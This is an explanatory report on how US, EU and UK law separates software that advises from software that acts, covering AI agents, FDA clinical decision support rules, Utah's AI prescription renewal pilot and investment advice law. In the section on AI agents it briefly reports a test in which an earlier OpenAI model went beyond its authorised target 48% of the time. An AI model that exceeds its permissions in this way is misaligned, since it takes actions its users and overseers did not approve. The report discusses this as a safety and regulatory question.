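# Advice or action: how regulators classify software, and where autonomous AI agents fall

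## What counts as advice, what counts as action, and what an AI agent does

Many laws treat software that recommends an action differently from software that carries it out. A program that suggests a drug dose to a doctor may need no clearance from a regulator, while the pump that delivers the dose does. A warning light that tells a driver the car is drifting leaves the driver in charge, but it is less clear who is in charge when a system steers the car back. Lawmakers mostly wrote these rules for products that did one or the other. AI agents do both, often within the same minute, and existing bodies of law classify them differently.

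A recommendation, or advice, is an output that proposes a choice to someone else whose job is to decide. An action is a step that changes something outside the system, such as placing an order, prescribing a drug or sending a message. Sometimes there is an approval step between the two, where a person must accept a proposed action before it takes effect.

### The stages of a task

Most tasks that people delegate to another person or a machine have five stages. One example is a household using software to find cheaper electricity. A law could draw the line between advice and action at any of the five stages.

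| Stage | What happens in the household | What a legal line at this stage would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Gather information | The software reads last year's bills and collects tariffs from suppliers | Any software that handles the data, even if it never suggests anything |
| Recommend | A message appears: tariff B would save £140 a year | Anyone who recommends, even if the householder ignores the message |
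| Approve | The householder reads the comparison and clicks "switch" | Software whose user had no real chance to refuse |
| Execute | The software signs the new contract and cancels the old one | Only software that changes something in the world |
| Monitor | The software watches prices and switches again in spring | Software with standing permission to act again without asking |

A comparison website stops after the second stage, but a switching service with standing permission carries out all five. The householder may learn of the second switch from a bank statement.

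The stages are less separate than they look in the table. A householder who approves tariff B is choosing only from the tariffs the software found. If the search missed the cheapest supplier, the software had already made much of the decision before the householder saw a recommendation.

Chan (2026), in *When AI Acts*, uses email to illustrate the difference between assisting and acting. A tool that drafts a reply for someone to review is assisting that person, while a system that reads the inbox, drafts the replies and sends them is acting. Chan, a lawyer writing about UK regulation, argues that consumer and data protection law apply in full once software deals with third parties or carries out transactions. That test works well for consumer law but is slightly too simple for data protection, since software that only drafts a reply has already read somebody's personal data.

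### Why laws draw the line at all

One reason for treating advice and action differently predates software. A human adviser's client still makes the decision. She can get a second opinion, wait or do nothing, and the adviser has no power over her money or body until she agrees. Someone with discretion, meaning authority to decide and act for a client without asking each time, does have that power. This is the usual argument for placing heavier duties on them.

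Customers can make poor choices even when they approve every step themselves. In research that Chan describes, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, warned that AI agents could nudge people towards options that suit the business, and that people who defer too readily to automated decisions may become less able to question them.

An approval step also lets a person catch a mistake before it does any damage. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment with very little of this protection. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of a small office vending machine, where it had to choose stock, set prices and make a profit. Claude found suppliers and adjusted the stock to what employees wanted, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and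 ended the month with a loss. Months later, results in Anthropic's own offices improved substantially with better models and a second AI agent acting as "CEO". At the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

A manager who had to approve each purchase would probably have rejected the fish. Human review works best on errors that show up in one place, so someone approving the metal cube sales one at a time might have seen nothing odd while the loss built up. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly observe that the trouble in the experiment as a whole ran through the agent's conduct and did not come from a single wrong output.

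It also depends on the reviewer continuing to judge each suggestion. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear risk that people who approve a machine's suggestions will at some point stop judging them and start rubber-stamping them. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

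The distinction also affects who is responsible when something goes wrong. Reed and colleagues describe regulation as resting on the idea that those who control an activity can take responsibility for it. In their view, software that only analyses and presents information is consistent with this idea, because a person still makes the final decision, at least in theory, and the firm must train its staff to make it properly. Software that both makes decisions and carries them out separates control from responsibility, because the firm is responsible for an act that nobody there chose and perhaps nobody there could have foreseen.

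The UK's regulators sound more confident. The Competition and Markets Authority's guidance of March 2026 makes businesses responsible for their AI agents even if another company designed or supplied them, and the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, takes the same position on the agents that organisations develop, deploy or integrate. The regulators are saying who must answer for an agent, while Reed and colleagues doubt whether that party will have known enough to prevent the harm, so the two positions conflict less than they first appear to. Reed and colleagues also point out that the law on human agents and on faulty machines doesn't settle the matter, because liability for either depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions someone took.

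Each of these reasons for distinguishing advice from action depends on a person coming between the software's output and its effects. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents, by definition, don't meet this condition.

### The same line does different work in different fields

Advice can be exempt from regulation in medicine, but it can bring a company under regulation in finance. US law excludes some software from the medical device rules if it supports a health professional who can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Under EU law, a personal recommendation to buy or sell an investment is a service that generally needs a licence, whether or not the client follows it.

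Much of the difference depends on who receives the advice. The US medical exemption is for software that advises professionals, who are trained and could lose their licences. Investment advice often goes to savers who have no good way to judge it, and the person giving it may earn a commission on the product. A company whose assistant covers both health and money therefore gains little by insisting that it "only gives advice", because that description may help with the medical regulator but hurt with the financial one.

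Five legal tests have grown out of these concerns, each in its own field:

- Under US medical device rules, a good deal depends on whether a professional can check the output and the reasons behind it.
- Under EU trading rules, an order counts as algorithmic if a machine set part of it, such as its timing, price or quantity.
- In vehicle law, what matters is who was assigned the task of driving, the human or the system.
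- Under laws on automated decisions, it matters how far people relied on the output, even if a person formally decided.
- Under the EU AI Act, the main question is what the system is for, according to the company that provides it.

None of these tests turns simply on who pressed the button.

### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans several steps towards a goal and uses tools to carry them out. Published definitions are similar but usually add that human involvement is limited. Gardhouse and colleagues write of "only limited human oversight", and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a study by Luca Nannini and colleagues, refers to "reduced human involvement". A general agent is one offered for many kinds of task, not built for one regulated use.

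Reed and colleagues distinguish the user's goal autonomy, the freedom to decide what the agent should achieve, from the agent's solution autonomy, the freedom to work out how. A householder who types "get me cheaper electricity" has decided little beyond the goal. The agent picks the websites, the order of the steps and what to do if a form fails, and it can change its plan as new information comes in. It may also bring in other agents.

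The language model in an AI agent produces text, and the software around it, called a scaffold or harness, carries out the actions. The developer gives the model a list of tools, such as a web search, a calendar and a payment service. When the model writes a request for a tool in an agreed format, known as a function call, the scaffold runs the request and returns the result as text. The model uses that result to write its next step. This cycle of reasoning, acting and observing, known as ReAct, repeats until the model finishes the task or reaches a limit.

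In the household example, the agent might write a plan, call a tool to open last year's bills, search for tariffs, write a comparison, ask whether renewable power matters, and then fill in and submit a supplier's form. The comparison and the question are text for a person to read. Opening the bills is tool use, but it changes nothing outside the system. Submitting the form is an action that may lead to a contract. The same model produces every step, and it moves from advice to action by making one more function call.

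Whether a piece of text stays a suggestion therefore depends heavily on the scaffold. Osmond and Jego (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that even the largest and newest model has no agency if it only generates text, while a smaller and older one is highly agentic if it runs in a loop with permission to change a database. They want regulators to look at the developer's standing instructions to the model, the model's access permissions and isolation from other systems, and the code that runs the loop. Their main point is right, because a developer can turn an adviser into an actor and back again without changing the model, just by switching a setting such as whether the agent must ask before it submits a form.

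They go too far in attributing an agent's overreach entirely to the developer's failure to restrict its access, because models differ in what they do with the access they have. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

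### What agents can do on their own

The tasks OpenAI lists for GPT-6 Astra are ones a human office assistant would do: filling in online forms, updating customer records, organising a calendar, and installing and testing software. Several of them change records that other people depend on.

The best-known measure of how much agents can do comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which an agent should succeed half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the length of task leading models can complete was doubling about every 3.6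 months. It also cites a report in the news outlet The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a human about a work week.

A horizon of a work week describes how hard the task is. It doesn't mean that an agent works unattended for a week, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's standard tasks also come with clear instructions and need little background, so METR suggests comparing the agent with a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't yet know the project.

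AI models do worse on messier work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's measurements. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because they compare different sets of tasks and rest on an extrapolation, but the direction agrees with Hong's finding.

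Agents' weak performance is no reason for the law to wait, because an agent can have permission to do a job it does badly. For example, an agent that has misread the bills can still sign the contract.

### No legal category of "agent"

Osmond and Jego reviewed eleven regulatory and policy frameworks and found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI. Even the informal descriptions conflict. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, uses "agentic AI" only for systems that coordinate several agents, so a single agent with access to a bank account would not qualify.

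The EU AI Act has no such category either. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that "AI agent" has no legal definition, and that the Act's existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are enough to cover agents. The Commission calls its thinking preliminary.

Under the Act, an AI system is one that infers from its input how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". Because the list includes both recommendations and decisions, software that recommends an electricity contract and an agent that signs it are both AI systems, whether or not the householder gives the final approval.

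## Medical software: exempt if a professional can check the advice

Clinical decision support is software that gives information or recommendations to help with a medical decision. It ranges from a pop-up warning about a penicillin allergy to a program that marks possible tumours on a scan. In the United States, such software can be a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Many devices need FDA clearance before anyone can sell them. Congress excluded some of this software from the definition of a device in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. The exemption, section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, covers software that advises health professionals, provided they can check the advice themselves.

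### The four criteria

The FDA explains how it reads the exemption in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued on 6 January and corrected on 29 January. A piece of software must meet all four criteria, and each concerns what the developer intends the software to do:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from a system that measures the body.
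2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

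Because criteria 1 and 2 limit the inputs, much software that only advises isn't exempt. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor counts as a pattern, and software that analyses it is a device. So is a program that highlights a suspicious area on a mammogram, even though the radiologist makes every decision. The FDA says it has regulated such products as devices for many years. There is also a practical reason for the limits, since a doctor can compare a recommendation with a guideline but can't easily redo a measurement that software took from thousands of pixels.

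The criteria also do not cover software that carries out a decision. A single product can have some functions that are exempt and others that are devices. For example, an AI agent might summarise a patient's record, list possible treatments, then choose a drug and issue the prescription. The first two functions would be exempt if they met the other conditions, but choosing and prescribing the drug would not be.

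### Why independent review matters most

A doctor who looks up a drug interaction in a reference book isn't using a medical device. Software that shows her the same page faster leaves her in much the same position. She can see where the advice comes from, compare it with what she knows about the patient and ignore it if it doesn't fit. An FDA review would add cost and delay to a product whose mistakes she is equipped to catch. Congress wrote this reasoning into criterion 4, which requires that exempt software let the professional review the basis for a recommendation so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on it.

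Criterion 4 also gives companies a reason to show doctors how their software reached its recommendation, because otherwise they have to show the FDA that the software works.

The difference is clearest in two of the FDA's examples. Both describe software that searches a database of clinical studies to rank treatments for a patient, using the diagnosis and demographic details from the patient's record. The version for cancer drugs can be exempt because it gives the doctor the full study reports, summarizes each study's strength and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The version for depression treatments doesn't provide the full reports or identify the closest matches, so it is a device.

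To meet criterion 4, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what the software is for, what information it needs, how it works and how well it performed in validation studies. The software should also alert the doctor when information is missing from the patient's record. Good performance alone doesn't meet the criterion. One program in the guidance, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The FDA still classifies it as a device because the doctor can't tell which variables mattered most or whether the results would hold for her own patients.

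Accuracy is not one of the four criteria, so a mediocre program could be exempt because a professional can check the basis for its advice, while an excellent program without that feature is not. Congress added some protection by excluding software that belongs in class III, the highest-risk class of device, from the exemption. The government can also end a function's exemption, after giving notice and taking comments, if it finds that the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

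Automation bias is a harder problem for the argument. The FDA notes that it can lead people to follow bad advice or to miss something because no alert appeared. Criterion 4 deals with this only indirectly, since it covers whether the developer has made it possible for doctors to check the advice, not whether they do so on a busy ward.

### Lists, directives and deadlines

Under criterion 3, the software must leave the professional something to decide. The FDA accepts a list of treatment options, even a ranked one, but not "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive", which it considers a replacement for or direction of the professional's judgement.

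Sometimes, though, only one option makes medical sense. Software that gives only that option still fails criterion 3, but the FDA now uses enforcement discretion, meaning it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against the software if it meets the other criteria. The guidance illustrates the policy's limits with pairs of nearly identical products.

| Use | What the FDA will leave alone | What it still regulates |
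|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The same prediction for the next 24 hours |
| Infection | Recommends a specific antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | The same function, if it also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose bacterial infections |
| Back pain | Recommends conservative care or referral to a surgical specialist for chronic pain | Recommends a care pathway for acute pain after an injury |
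| Lung transplant | Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after surgery | Predicts death in surgery or in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care |

In all these examples, the software makes a recommendation or prediction and a professional decides what to do. The antibiotic program becomes regulated when it starts to read spectroscopy data, because that data is a signal and criterion 1 rules out software that reads signals. The FDA would also start enforcing its rules against the heart program if it added genetic variants with no established relevance to the diagnosis, because a doctor would have no accepted source to check them against.

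The 24-hour prediction is different because it leaves less time. The FDA says that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can't meet criterion 4, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. It adds that automation bias gets worse under time pressure. For the same reason, software that analyses a patient's record for signs of sepsis and sounds an alarm is a device. This fits the purpose of the exemption, since a right to check is of little use to someone who has to act at once. But the guidance sets no cut-off between a risk within 24 hours and a risk at some point in the future, so the boundary is less clear.

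Software that advises patients or their carers remains a device, however well the software explains its advice, even though software that gives the same list of treatments to a doctor can be exempt. One of the FDA's examples is a program that helps a person with diabetes calculate an insulin dose before a meal. It fails criterion 3 because its user is not a health professional, and criterion 4 because the decision is urgent. Under separate policies, the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules on some low-risk patient software, but that software is not exempt.

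An approval step isn't enough to exempt software either. Software that uses scans to draw up a radiation treatment plan is a device under the guidance even though a professional reviews the plan.

### What changed from 2022

The FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, was stricter. It treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation or a risk score for a particular disease. The law firm Covington notes that developers seemed to need a list of options for every situation, even if only one was medically appropriate. A rule that encourages companies to add worse options to a correct answer is hard to defend on safety grounds.

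The 2026 guidance solves that problem without changing how the FDA reads the statute. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the result is the same for developers for now, but that the FDA can withdraw its discretion. A company that builds a business on a single-answer product is relying on the agency's current policy. Covington observes that the FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate", so the company also has to judge for itself when only one option meets that description.

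The FDA's treatment of urgent decisions has changed little in practice. In 2022 the agency excluded software for such decisions from the exemption under criterion 3, and critics objected that the statute contains no such limit. It now applies the limit under criterion 4, where the statute's text supports it better, although many of its examples of urgent software still fail both criteria. The FDA also asks developers to put the information that matters most for a decision first and avoid overloading the reader. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome this because they thought the earlier disclosure requirements were virtually impossible to meet.

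Critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, had argued that it added conditions Congress never wrote and held back useful products. Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner at the time of the revision, said the new text would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Covington sees helpful clarifications but no fundamental deregulatory shift. Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the FDA had at times been too cautious about low-risk software, but they ask whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety, because risk scores and likely diagnoses can harm patients if nobody has properly validated them. Their concern is fair because the new policy frees some products from review before sale without requiring anyone else to review them.

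Neither version explains much about how the exemption applies to large language models. The 2026 text mentions AI only in a list of methods that a developer might describe, and Covington notes that the text leaves open how the FDA will treat medical chatbots for clinicians or prescription renewals written by AI. Criterion 4 is the difficult one for these products because, although a doctor can check a guideline that a model quotes, she may see only a written explanation when the model bases its answer on a patient's whole history. That explanation may not match how the model produced the answer.

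### Europe regulates the advice as well

EU law has no equivalent exemption for advice that a professional can check. Under Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least a class IIa device. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. From class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the product before the company can sell it.

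The difference shows up in ordinary software. In *Snitem*, a 2017 case about French prescribing software, the EU's Court of Justice held that a program is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses, even if it doesn't act in or on the human body. The court was applying the law that preceded the current Regulation, but its reasoning still applies. The FDA, by contrast, lists alerts about drug interactions and allergies among the functions that can be exempt.

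The argument for the European approach is that bad advice can harm a patient when a doctor follows it. Rule 11 scales the scrutiny to the harm that a wrong decision could do, whether or not the doctor actually checks the advice. The drawback is that fairly modest tools face an outside assessment, which especially burdens small companies. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the device rules, including Rule 11, so that more software could fall into the lower classes.

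An international framework takes a position between the two. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group that includes the US and EU authorities, published it in 2014, and the FDA still refers developers to it. It sorts software by how much its output matters to a medical decision:

- Software *informs* clinical management if it sets out options or gathers information, without prompting immediate action.
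- It *drives* clinical management if its output guides the next step, for example by sorting patients by urgency or picking up early signs of disease.
- It *treats or diagnoses* if its output leads to action immediately or soon, including through a connected device that delivers a therapy.

The framework combines these categories with how serious the patient's situation is. Category IV has the greatest impact on patients and category I the least.

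| Role of the software | Critical situation | Serious situation | Non-serious situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | IV | III | II |
| Drives clinical management | III | II | I |
| Informs clinical management | II | I | I |

The table puts a program that sets out options for a stroke patient in the same category as one that treats a minor complaint by itself. It also ranks a diagnosis with a treatment, although a diagnosis is only information, because doctors tend to act on it straight away. The EU's guidance on Rule 11 uses a version of this table, but puts even the bottom right corner in class IIa.

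### Automated insulin delivery: software that acts

An automated insulin delivery system gives insulin without anyone approving each dose. It has a glucose sensor under the skin, an insulin pump and a control algorithm. Typically, the sensor takes a reading every five minutes, the algorithm predicts where glucose is heading, and the pump delivers more insulin, less or none. Most systems are "hybrid", meaning the user still has to enter meals. Overnight they run by themselves, which is much of their value because someone asleep can't approve a dose.

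The FDA approved the first hybrid system, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, in September 2016. In December 2019 it authorised Tandem's Control-IQ, the first controller designed to work with compatible pumps and sensors from different manufacturers. FDA regulations describe this kind of controller as a device that automatically calculates drug doses and commands a connected pump to deliver them. The EU names closed-loop systems as an example of class III devices.

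These products meet almost none of the conditions for the US exemption, because they analyse a continuous signal, serve a patient, make urgent decisions and carry them out. Regulators have still authorised them. The task is narrow, with one drug and one main measurement, so a manufacturer can test the algorithm in clinical trials, cap the doses and define what happens if the sensor fails.

The FDA also classifies a mealtime dose calculator as a device, even though it leaves the injection to the patient. So for software that patients use, whether it advises or acts mainly affects how much evidence the FDA will want, not whether the agency has authority over it.

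### Utah's prescription renewals

Prescription renewal gives software a much wider range of decisions than insulin control does. Utah officials announced a pilot with the company Doctronic in January 2026 (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). They called Doctronic's system the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills. They argued that renewals make up about 80% of all medication activity, and that delays lead people to miss doses and end up in hospital.

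A patient goes to a dedicated website and proves who they are. The chatbot asks about their prescriptions and medical history, and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription and send it to a pharmacy. Otherwise, it passes the patient to a doctor at Doctronic's telehealth service. According to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), the list of drugs it can renew has 190 entries, including blood thinners. *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (Aaron and Robertson, 2026) also mentions corticosteroids, statins, antidepressants and hormones. Doctronic excludes controlled substances, ADHD drugs and injectable drugs (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026).

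The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but a physician must write any new prescription or change a dose. In the pilot's first phase, a physician reviews every refill before it reaches the pharmacist, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In the second phase, the AI may send refills directly to the pharmacist. Each group of drugs can move to the second phase only after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the state's approval.

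Whether Doctronic gives advice or takes action therefore depends on the phase. The state advertised "autonomous AI" from the start, but in July 2026 doctors were still reviewing every order. The company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. In the first phase, the software might have a case for the exemption if the reviewing doctors could see the basis for each recommendation. In the second, it would have no case. Pharmacists count as health professionals under the FDA's guidance, but they would be receiving a prescription to fill rather than a recommendation to evaluate.

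#### A licence or a device

Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate by licensing doctors, while the FDA regulates medical products. By this argument, Utah can waive its own rules to let software prescribe.

Bressman (2026), a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, disagrees. He argues in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* that the software meets the definition of a device under the FDA's own guidance. He also points to a bill in Congress that would let AI systems prescribe with a state's approval, which suggests that current law is at best unsettled.

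Bressman has the better argument about the device rules, because professional licensing and device regulation can apply together. A surgeon needs a state licence, and the robot she operates with needs FDA clearance. Utah's documents support this. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) leaves federal law in force and makes the company responsible for obtaining any federal permits it needs. The office also says that the pilots don't interfere with the FDA's authority and that a licensed physician's name is on every refill. These statements weaken the claim that an AI is prescribing under a state waiver.

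The FDA has said little about whether Doctronic needs authorisation. In early 2026 it declined to comment because the issue was outside its purview, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. In July a spokesperson told reporters that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots and was committed to encouraging innovation while keeping safety central, which left the question open. But in August the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, and Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists prescribing medication as an example of a fully autonomous function. This seems inconsistent with the idea that only the states regulate prescribing by software.

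#### The doctors' objection

In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. It mainly argues that a renewal is a new medical decision, in which someone should check for side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. The board's chairman, Alan Smith, gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient has since developed a stomach ulcer.

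Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes laws to license medical AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the resistance comes mainly from health workers' economic fears. That may be part of the reason, but it doesn't address Smith's point about ulcers. The state has since removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative found in some headache medicines, from the list.

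The early safety results are reassuring but limited. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. Where the AI and the supervising clinicians disagreed, Doctronic's analyses put the risk no higher than "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers found possible weaknesses when they deliberately tried to misuse the system. A doctor approved every order during this phase, so these results can't show what would happen without that approval. In Doctronic's own published study, which covered a different task, its diagnoses matched those of human doctors in 80% of 500 telehealth consultations.

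Utah has gone beyond letting AI renew prescriptions. In October 2026 Nolla Health announced a state-authorised pilot in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne, as ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports. Two physicians approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For up to 500 patients after that, the AI issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the last stage, a physician checks a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or an escalation. The app scans the patient's face, so under the FDA's guidance it would probably fail criterion 1 even if it only advised a dermatologist.

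### UpDoc: a language model around a fixed protocol

In December 2025, the FDA cleared insulin software from the company UpDoc as a prescription product for adults with type 2 diabetes, after finding it substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an existing insulin dosing system. The most detailed public account is *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get this kind of clearance.

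The product has two main parts. A conversation service talks to the patient and collects information such as glucose readings, meals and symptoms. A separate clinical service calculates the insulin instruction from rules the patient's health provider set in advance, including the dosing algorithm, glucose targets and safety limits. Given the same data and settings, it always produces the same dose. UpDoc may make certain planned changes without a new application, but only if they preserve this fixed dosing logic.

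Innolitics infers that a language model handles the conversation but plays no part in setting the dose. That matches UpDoc's patents and earlier public statements, though the FDA's public record doesn't identify the model. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, published on 10 June 2026, found no sign that the FDA had authorised any generative AI device. Two weeks later, UpDoc announced FDA clearance for what it called the first software device with patient-facing language models. The model's limited role may explain this apparent contradiction. It isn't certain that the announcement concerned the December clearance, and Innolitics allows that there may be a newer one.

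UpDoc advises patients, who still inject the insulin themselves, whereas an insulin pump delivers it automatically. A clinician approves the rules beforehand and doesn't have to approve each instruction. Working from approved rules makes the product much easier to test than a model that chooses treatments freely, and UpDoc obtained its December clearance without submitting a clinical trial.

The language model still poses a risk in this design. Innolitics points out that the main danger is now the model passing on the wrong facts, rather than inventing a dose. If a patient reports a glucose level of 90 and the model records 190, the protocol will calculate a dose for the wrong number unless a safety check catches the error.

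## Finance: a machine-set order is algorithmic trading even if a person approves it

Two kinds of financial rules apply to investment software. Conduct rules protect the client and depend on whether a firm informs her, advises her, carries out her orders or decides for her. Trading rules protect the market and, in the EU, depend on whether a computer set any part of an order. Requiring a person's approval can change how the conduct rules classify a service, but makes almost no difference under the trading rules.

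### The ladder of investment services

Suppose a saver has £20,000 to invest. A firm can help her in four ways, which UK and EU law treat differently.

| Service | What the firm does | Who chooses the investment | What the firm must check about her |
|---|---|---|---|
| General information | Explains how funds work or lists their charges | The saver | Nothing |
| Personal recommendation | Tells her that fund A would suit her | The saver, on the firm's advice | Whether fund A is suitable for her |
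| Execution on instruction | Buys fund A because she asked for it | The saver | Whether she understands the risks, if the product is complex; often nothing if it is simple |
| Management with discretion | Buys and sells for her without asking each time | The firm | Whether its decisions are suitable for her |

To judge suitability, the firm has to find out what a client knows about investing, what she owns and owes, how large a loss she could bear and what she wants the money for. It may then recommend only investments that suit her. Executing an order requires a lighter test, called appropriateness, which covers only her knowledge and experience. If she orders an option she doesn't seem to understand, the firm warns her, but she can usually go ahead anyway. For a simple product such as a listed share, a firm that only carries out her order can often skip the appropriateness test.

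A firm that recommends a fund to a client owes her a heavier duty than one that only carries out her order to buy it, even though only the purchase changes anything in the world. The duty is heavier because the recommendation influences her choice. When a manager has discretion to trade for her, the suitability duty also covers trades she learns about only afterwards.

Whether a client must approve each trade affects how regulators classify the service. If software picks investments and the client must accept each one, the firm is giving advice. If the software has standing permission to trade, the firm is managing the client's money and needs authorisation for that service. In both cases, the firm must assess whether the investments suit the client. Under EU rules, automating that assessment doesn't reduce the firm's responsibility for it, so a "robo-adviser" has the same duty as a human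 adviser.

### Why American newsletters are exempt

The US Investment Advisers Act of 1940 requires many people who sell advice about securities to register, but it excludes the publisher of any "bona fide" newspaper or financial publication of general and regular circulation. The Supreme Court's *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) is the leading case on the scope of that exclusion.

Christopher Lowe ran a registered advisory company. Courts convicted him of several offences, including misappropriating a client's money. In 1981 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, revoked the company's registration and barred him from working with any adviser. He kept publishing newsletters. The main one recommended particular stocks and bullion and had between 3,000 and 19,000 subscribers. The SEC sued to stop him, and an appeals court sided with the agency, comparing Lowe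 to a disbarred lawyer who keeps selling legal advice.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision. Lowe's newsletters named specific securities, but the advice wasn't tailored to any reader's portfolio or needs, and anyone could buy the newsletters. The Court read "bona fide" as describing the publication, so the publisher's criminal record didn't matter. It also found that the newsletters met the requirement of regular circulation, although Lowe had advertised two issues a month and produced eight in 15 months.

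Lowe's lawyers argued on free-speech grounds that requiring the government's permission to publish an opinion about a share price amounted to licensing the press. The government answered, in a brief that the US Department of Justice has published, that it may license professions even if doing so indirectly affects speech. Five justices relied on the wording of the Act to avoid the constitutional question, though they thought Congress had drafted the exclusion with press freedom in mind. Three others would have ruled for Lowe on free-speech grounds.

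The case for leaving newsletter advice unregulated is good as long as readers know it isn't tailored to them and can compare it with other newsletters or ignore it. The case is weaker when the advice is personal. Lowe also advertised a telephone hotline for subscribers, and the trial court barred him from giving them information by telephone, by individual letter or in person. He didn't contest the ban on personal advice by hotline in the Supreme Court. A chatbot that considers someone's debts and pension before naming a fund is more like the hotline than the newsletter.

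The argument also weakens when nobody thinks about the advice before acting on it. In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), a federal appeals court considered Recurrence, a program that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures. Its sellers promoted it as a system to follow without second-guessing the signals. The court held that the First Amendment didn't excuse the sellers from registering as advisers. The signals worked like commands to a machine, and the court thought it irrelevant that a human customer passed them on.

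Some newsletter subscribers authorise a broker to copy every trade the newsletter recommends. The publisher then comes close to having discretion over their accounts, even if the text is the same as it would be for a subscriber who only reads it. In 2006 a federal court in Vermont refused to dismiss the SEC's case against one such publisher, Terry's Tips, which the SEC accused of acting as an unregistered adviser.

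### The Mills Review and advice from chatbots

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how firms treat their customers. Its board asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to study how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. *The Mills Review* (Mills, July 2026) concludes that the regulatory framework is broadly sound but that AI is putting pressure on the boundary between advice and guidance.

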